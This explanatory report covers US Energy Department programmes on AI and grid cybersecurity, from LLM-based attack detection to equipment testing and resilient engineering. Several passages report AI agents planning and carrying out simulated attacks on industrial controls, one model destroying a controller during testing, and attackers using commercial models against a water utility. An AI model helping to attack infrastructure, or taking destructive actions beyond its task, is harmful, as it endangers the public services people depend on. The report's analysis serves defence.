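C2E2 uses an LLM to automate the preparation. Its inputs are physical measurements, data from the computer network, and a description of each component's type, location and connections. The software puts these into text, and the LLM converts the text into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of each description. Components in similar situations should get similar numbers. A smaller machine-learning model, called a classifier, then uses the embeddings to detect an attack and identify the component it affects. Training now takes a couple of hours, and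 Sandia reports 95 percent accuracy.

The team published the method in a 2025 paper that won an award at a workshop of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE). In the test described in Sandia National Laboratories' *Using words to look for glitches*, the researchers added 45 rooftop solar systems and 19 electric vehicles to the IEEE 123-bus model, a standard simulation of a local distribution network. They simulated a stealthy attack on solar inverters that help to control voltage. Two classifiers were both very successful at detecting and locating the attack.

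This result is promising, but the test was narrow. Both the network and the attack were simulated, and real networks have broken sensors, outdated maps and poorly documented equipment. Sandia doesn't say in its accounts which data the 95 percent figure comes from. The comparison with 85 percent is also a little unclear, because Sandia gave the 85 percent figure for detecting threats, while the Department of Energy's *CESER and Sandia National Lab are Using AI* (2026) gives the 95 percent figure for detecting and locating them. If both figures measure the same thing, errors fell by two-thirds, from 15 percent to 5 percent.

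### False alarms

Neither Sandia nor CESER gives a false alarm rate in these accounts, and for a utility that could matter more than overall accuracy. As an illustration, suppose that C2E2 is right 95 percent of the time on both attacks and normal data, and that one reading in 10,000 comes from an attack. A million readings would then produce these results:

| Illustrative readings | Alarm | No alarm |
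|---|---|---|
| 100 from attacks | 95 | 5 |
| 999,900 normal | 49,995 | 949,905 |

There would be about 500 false alarms for every true alarm. A network with 64 devices, as in Sandia's simulation, would produce around 4,600 false alarms a day if each device sent one reading a minute. Operators would soon ignore them. Accuracy is also misleading when attacks are this rare, since a detector that never raised an alarm would be 99.99 percent accurate.

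The real false alarm rate may be much lower, and a utility could reduce it further by requiring several alarms in a row. If errors were independent, the chance of three consecutive false alarms would be 0.05³, or about one in 8,000. But they probably wouldn't be, because the cause of one false alarm, such as an unusual pattern of cloud over the solar panels, may still be there a minute later.

A simpler, common statistical rule flags any reading more than three standard deviations from the average. If normal readings follow a bell curve, this rule produces about 2,700 false alarms per million readings, far fewer than in the illustration. However, it would miss attacks that keep readings within normal ranges, which C2E2 is meant to catch. In *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Numeric Anomaly Detection in Power Systems*, Liu and Wu (2025) built their test of LLMs around this rule and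 suggest further research on combining LLMs with conventional detectors.

LLMs can also hallucinate, producing false information. In C2E2 the LLM prepares the data, so a hallucination could corrupt the evidence before the classifier receives it. The system might then miss a real attack or report one that doesn't exist. Sandia plans to study this next, and Fragkos wants to test the system with a utility afterwards. CESER's announcement in September 2026 described C2E2 as already "enabling utility operators to secure the grid", which seems premature for a tool that had not yet been tested with a utility.

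### Newer projects

In *Multiple teams receive funding to protect energy infrastructure against AI-enabled threats* (August 2026), Sandia National Laboratories announced four projects with AI-FORTS funding. One, GANDALF, builds on C2E2. It will test how accurately and quickly LLMs find anomalies in tables of grid data, and develop ways to measure hallucinations. Another, CALYPSO, is meant to show operators the cause of each alarm and the system's confidence, which would help them decide which to investigate first. It will run on computers close to the equipment it monitors.

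STAISYS will put AI into emulated energy systems, attack the AI and measure the effects statistically. This could reveal some effects that testing a model in isolation would miss, before the model is used on a real grid. For example, an altered input that causes a forecasting error might lead to an outage or do no harm, depending on whether other safeguards catch the error.

CyPhyAI goes furthest towards autonomy: it will analyse network and physical data, choose a response to an attack, and either recommend the response or carry it out itself. In 2024 CESER thought autonomous control of energy systems was unlikely in the near term, and in 2026 it is funding research on a limited form of it.

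The argument for autonomy is speed. Fragkos gives the example of ten AI agents attacking a system at once, which could leave people too little time to examine all the data. But an autonomous system could disconnect a substation because of a false alarm, causing the kind of outage it was supposed to prevent. An attacker might also learn to trigger that response. A cautious utility could let the AI take easily reversed steps, such as blocking a suspicious network connection, but require a person to approve anything that would cut power to customers.

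University research suggests that deliberate triggering is a realistic concern. Several studies by Saman Zonouz's laboratory at Georgia Tech have shown that false or manipulated data can trick AI systems, according to the university's *GT Cybersecurity Expert Helping to Chart the Future of AI* (2026). Zonouz argues for a grid that keeps operating safely even when its AI fails. The Energy Department funds much of the laboratory's work, though Georgia Tech doesn't say whether the money comes from CESER. Cornell Tech's part in the inverter project is a clearer example of CESER-funded university research.

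CESER also funds AI for dealing with faults, whether or not an attacker caused them. One Sandia project uses AI to improve travelling-wave protection, which locates a fault by timing the electrical waves that the fault sends along a line. Suppose the wave reaches one end of a 100-kilometre line 100 microseconds before the other. At close to the speed of light, it travels about 30 kilometres in that time, so the fault is about (100 − 30) ÷ 2 = 35 kilometres from the nearer end. Locating faults is harder on local distribution networks because their lines are short and have many branches, which reflect the waves. Finding a fault quickly is especially valuable where a damaged line could start a wildfire.

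Other work concerns how a failure spreads. In Federal News Network's *Energy Department leans on AI to harden the grid, military installations* (2026), which covers CESER and Argonne National Laboratory, Energy Department officials say AI is helping them find weak points in the grid and model how critical systems depend on one another. A gas-fired power plant, for example, needs fuel from a pipeline whose compressors may need electricity from the same plant. A model of the grid alone would miss this loop, and a utility relying on it might plan to restart the plant with gas that can't arrive until the power is back.

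## Protecting equipment and operations from attackers who use AI

*AI is getting better at hacking power, water systems* (Sabin, October 2026) describes a study of how well AI models plan attacks on industrial controls. The security company Frenos gave ten models information about potential targets, such as the software that monitors water treatment, and asked them to work out the steps to achieve a particular objective. Of the nearly 17,000 tests, 2,520 were attempts at a complete attack plan.

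| Models in the Frenos study | Attempts that produced a successful plan |
|---|---|
| Three best performers | About 90% |
| Strongest foreign open-weight model | 36.2% |
| Three models that Frenos considered to be at the frontier | 17.9% to 31.9% |
| Strongest US open-weight model | 5.2% |

Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, so its developer can't watch for misuse or cut off a user. That makes the 36.2 percent figure worrying even though it is far below the best result.

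Each model made about 252 attempts on average, so chance doesn't explain gaps this large. The cause is hard to identify because Frenos did not name the models. The study covered only planning, and a plan that looks right may fail in a real plant. But Frenos used a fairly simple setup, and its co-founder Harry Thomas thinks better tools would have improved the scores. Frenos sells security testing for operational technology, so it benefits commercially from alarming results.

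Other tests have let AI carry out the attack. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on a simulated attack on an industrial control system, which takes seven steps according to *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that in May 2026 a newer version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. The simulated network had no active defences, and the model started with access to it.

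Booz Allen, a consultancy that works for the US government, found in October that its AI agents met every objective in eight scenarios in an isolated laboratory, according to *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (Townsend, 2026). The agents adapted when something blocked them and moved physical equipment. In one case, they got from the edge of the network to the industrial controls in just over 16 minutes.

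In a September test, researchers at the security company Forescout asked Claude models to adapt an attack on one industrial controller to a similar one, Cybersecurity Dive reported. The first model struggled. A stronger one needed eight hours and the researchers' help to avoid dead ends, then ruined the controller while trying to improve the attack. These difficulties are only partly reassuring, because a utility would lose the controller even if an attacker ruined it by accident.

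### Real attacks

Between December 2025 and February 2026, attackers used Claude and OpenAI's GPT models to help plan and conduct an attack on a water utility in the Monterrey area of Mexico, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI and Anthropic LLMs Used in Critical Infrastructure Cyber-Attack, Warns Dragos*. They seriously compromised the utility's business network. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) reports that they tried to reach the control systems but failed.

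In August 2026, the Energy Department joined NSA, CISA, the FBI and EPA in issuing a warning about Siemens controllers. *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* lists energy among the six most targeted sectors. The agencies think the attackers are probably studying their targets and refining their tools so that they can disrupt operations later. The agencies also say AI has greatly reduced the expertise and time needed to write such tools.

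Many attackers don't need AI. A group that US agencies believe is linked to Iran has been attacking controllers in government facilities, water systems and the energy sector since at least March 2026, using a method that doesn't rely on any software flaw, according to Help Net Security. In early August, dozens of water utilities in at least 12 states reported intrusions that allegedly involved Iranian hackers, according to *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools in attacks* (Greig, 2026). The Siemens warning mainly recommends ordinary precautions: taking controllers off the internet, installing patches, restricting access and monitoring for unusual activity. Some owners don't know their controllers are exposed to the internet, because a contractor set up the remote connection.

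Opinions differ on how long the gap between the tests and the incidents will last. One view is that wrecking a plant takes engineering knowledge that most hackers lack, as was roughly the case in Monterrey. Brian Proctor, the head of Frenos, told Greig that "the barrier that used to be expertise is now time". The laboratory results support Proctor's view, particularly those from Booz Allen, because its agents coped with unfamiliar systems. But none of these tests shows how AI would do against a well-defended utility whose staff were trying to stop it.

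CESER does not appear to have published an assessment of any particular model, including Mythos. Its closest response is Stormbreaker, the testbed for language models and agents that the Department of Energy (2026) announced in July. CESER also plans to add lessons on AI-enabled attacks to its training for utility staff. According to S&P Global, the June 2026 executive order provides more direct contact with AI companies and also set up a central channel for infrastructure operators, the government and frontier AI companies to get flaws patched before attackers exploit them.

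### CyTRICS

CyTRICS (Cyber Testing for Resilient Industrial Control Systems) looks for security flaws in equipment that many energy companies use. Idaho National Laboratory leads the work, and several other national laboratories take part. Manufacturers that have joined include Schweitzer Engineering Laboratories, Schneider Electric and Hitachi Energy. If one manufacturer's relay is in hundreds of substations, testing it once is much cheaper than having every utility test its own.

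CESER first identifies high-priority components and systems, and works with manufacturers and energy companies to select and obtain the ones to test. The Department of Energy can also buy high-risk components itself. This matters because manufacturers that volunteer their products may already take security seriously, and the least secure equipment might come from a company that would never volunteer.

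The laboratories then look for vulnerabilities and list the parts inside the equipment, which often come from other suppliers. If they find a flaw in a relay's communications software, and 30 other products contain the same software, CESER can use the list to find those products without 30 separate investigations. CESER works with the manufacturer and affected companies on a fix, and the findings can improve later designs and utilities' purchasing decisions.

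For fiscal 2027, CESER wants to test more equipment from the oil, gas and nuclear industries. It also plans to screen domestic and foreign equipment, especially equipment from countries that pose a national security risk. Alex Fitzsimmons, then CESER's head, told a House hearing that the government was trying to build domestic supply chains for technologies such as batteries and solar power, but that many systems already in use needed continuous testing, according to CyberScoop's *CESER chief touts AI projects as congressional Dems point to federal cuts*.

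The programme's target is to increase the number of critical systems tested by 10 percent a year, a rate that would double the number in just over seven years. The Department of Energy doesn't give the current number in its budget request, so the target could mean one extra system or dozens.

AI is improving much faster. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete had been doubling every 4.7 months, or increasing almost sixfold in a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend. The two rates measure different things, since a model that can complete tasks six times as long doesn't find six times as many flaws. Still, 10 percent looks like a target from before AI could do much of this work.

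Testing more equipment might not help much if manufacturers can't keep up with the flaws it reveals. Suppose manufacturers can fix 50 flaws a month and researchers report 40. If AI raises the number reported to 100, the backlog will grow by 50 a month and reach 600 after a year, and more testing would mostly add to it. Even after a manufacturer releases a fix, a utility may have to wait months for a planned shutdown to install it. With such a backlog, CESER could do more good by working out which flaws could cause a blackout, so that companies fix those first.

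The number of serious flaws that utilities have fixed, and how long each fix took, would be a better measure of success than the number of systems tested. One thorough test of a relay that half the industry uses could also be more useful than ten tests of rarely used devices.

AI might also speed up the testing. The Department of Energy's *Strategic Plan* (2026) lists improving supply chain testing tools as one of the planned uses of AI under AI-FORTS. If the tools halve the time for each test, the same staff could test twice as many systems, and CESER could easily exceed its target.

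The department describes CyTRICS as a programme for control equipment and leaves the testing of AI models to AI-FORTS and its testbeds. Neither programme might fully cover some products, such as a controller with a built-in AI model. An ordinary search for software flaws wouldn't show whether someone had tampered with the model's training data, and testing the model separately might miss a flaw in how the controller uses its output. It would make sense for the two programmes to test such products together, but the budget request doesn't mention a plan to do so.

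### Cyber-Informed Engineering

CyTRICS reduces the number of flaws an attacker can use. Engineers who use Cyber-Informed Engineering (CIE) assume that some flaws will remain and try to limit the physical damage an attacker can do with them. Idaho National Laboratory developed the approach, and Congress asked for a national CIE strategy in the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2020. The Energy Department published the strategy in June 2022. It covers awareness, education, tool development, and existing and future infrastructure.

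The first principle is for engineers to identify unacceptable consequences, such as an explosion or the loss of a transformer that takes years to replace, and then design the system so that a cyberattack can't cause them. Other principles include using physical controls where possible, leaving out unneeded digital features, layering defences, understanding how systems depend on one another, and planning to keep working when digital systems fail.

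Suppose an AI system schedules charging for a 20-megawatt-hour grid battery that can safely charge at 5 megawatts. The battery's power electronics can handle 8 megawatts in short bursts. On a hot afternoon, the AI sets the battery to charge at 8 megawatts continuously. An attacker may have altered the AI's temperature data, or its forecast may just be wrong. At roughly constant voltage, heat from electrical resistance rises with the square of the power, so the battery produces (8 ÷ 5)² = 2.56 times as much of this heat as it would at 5 megawatts.

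A CIE design might include a temperature switch that disconnects the battery at 55°C. Engineers would wire the switch directly to the breaker and give it no network connection, so neither the AI nor an attacker on the network could change the setting. The switch works the same way whether a hacker, a software bug or a bad forecast causes the overheating. Because it doesn't have to recognise an attack, it avoids much of the difficulty that AI detectors face.

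The AI can still do harm without overheating the battery. It might charge the battery at 5 megawatts for four hours in the evening, when electricity costs $200 per megawatt-hour, instead of overnight, when it costs $30. Ignoring energy losses, those 20 megawatt-hours would cost an extra 20 × ($200 − $30) = $3,400. More seriously, the battery might be empty when the grid needs it.

The problem gets worse if many batteries use the same software. An attacker who made 200 of them charge at once would add 1,000 megawatts of demand without pushing any single battery past its limit. An attacker might also overheat batteries so that their switches disconnect them during a power shortage. These switches protect only the batteries, so the grid needs separate protection. A utility could, for example, keep some batteries in reserve, outside the AI's control, or physically limit how much power a group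 of batteries can draw from one connection.

The 2022 strategy came out about five months before ChatGPT, so it predates most of the current concern about language models. The description of CIE in the 2026 Department of Energy plan covers digital connectivity, sensors, monitoring and control, but doesn't mention AI. The omission matters more for the scheduling errors than for preventing physical damage, because the switch works regardless of what sent the command. For scheduling, engineers would benefit from specific advice on how much authority to give an AI system and what should happen when its decisions are plausible but wrong.

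CIE also costs much less to apply while a substation is being designed than after it is built. The Department of Energy plans to keep working with standards organisations to include CIE in energy infrastructure standards. Those standards would eventually reach companies that have never dealt with CESER, though much of today's equipment will still be running for decades.

### The Energy Threat Analysis Center and CRISP

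CESER has the Energy Threat Analysis Center (ETAC) to warn utilities when someone is preparing to attack them, which CIE doesn't do. Companies contribute data from their networks and knowledge of their equipment to ETAC. The government adds intelligence about the attackers, some of which it can't share widely.

A utility and the government may each see only a small part of an attack. Suppose a utility notices a late-night login from an unfamiliar address and dismisses it as a contractor working odd hours. Sensors from CRISP, the information-sharing programme, detect the same address at two other utilities, and an intelligence analyst connects it to a foreign government. An engineer then points out that all three companies use the same brand of controller. The Energy Threat Analysis Center (ETAC) could warn other owners of that controller what to look for without revealing how the government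 identified the address.

CRISP focuses on business networks, which attackers often enter first, as they did in Monterrey, so its sensors may detect them before they reach any equipment. The sensors would probably miss an attacker who connected directly to a controller on the internet, like those in the Siemens warning. CESER's plan to automate more of the reporting would make it faster but would not close this gap.

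If an AI agent can get from the edge of a network to the controls in 16 minutes, the attack may be over before anyone at ETAC has read the first report. The centre is better suited to the weeks or months of preparation before an attack. Semafor reported in March 2026 that Fitzsimmons was especially worried about hackers who had already entered the business networks of critical infrastructure and were waiting for a useful moment. At that time, the US grid had still avoided a large-scale breach.

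In 2024 CESER said it would explore ways to use AI in ETAC. In its 2027 budget request, the Department of Energy proposes tracking and mitigating "a broad spectrum of AI-enabled cyber-attacks", but doesn't specify which kinds or how. It also proposes secure connections for the ETAC facility so that government and company analysts can work together with protected data. The department requests $18.5 million for all threat analysis, including ETAC and CRISP, and expects ETAC to rely mostly on existing tools.

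A warning also helps a company only if someone there can act on it. Fitzsimmons told Semafor that some military bases depend on small rural utilities with only one person working on IT. That person might benefit more from a contractor who disconnects exposed controllers than from a detailed report on a foreign hacking group. S&P Global reported that the Energy Department funds some help of this kind, including a programme run by the American Public Power Association that assesses local utilities' business and control systems.

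### Operating through compromise

If all these defences fail, CESER wants energy companies to "operate through compromise", which means keeping essential services running while an attacker is still inside some of their systems. In an ordinary recovery, a company shuts down the affected computers, cleans them and restarts them, but a utility that shut down everything suspicious might cause the blackout the attacker wanted.

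A utility has to decide in advance what is essential, because deciding during an attack would take hours it doesn't have. Suppose an attacker has compromised the system that remotely controls a utility's 60 substations, and the utility has 12 crews who can operate the equipment by hand. It can cut the remote connections, but it can staff only a fifth of the substations at a time. It might choose those that supply hospitals, water pumps and a military base, and leave the rest on their last safe settings.

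It also needs a way to check what the equipment is doing. Proctor's main worry about the Siemens campaign is a physical process "running in a state nobody in the control room can see". An attacker on the network can't change the reading on a separate gauge that an operator checks on site, although this method is slow and old-fashioned.

CESER is preparing such plans for various energy emergencies and running exercises on them. According to CyberScoop, Fitzsimmons described one scenario to Congress that combined severe weather, limited pipeline capacity and an opportunistic cyberattack by a foreign state. Combining them is sensible because the crews who would operate substations by hand might already be out repairing storm damage.

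The Department of Energy also wants to refine and pilot AI tools that keep essential functions going during an intrusion. These tools could help a utility with too few people to watch every substation. But an AI tool on a compromised network may receive the same false readings as the operators, and act on them faster. A utility would need to give the tool some measurements the attacker couldn't alter, and keep enough staff able to run the system without it.
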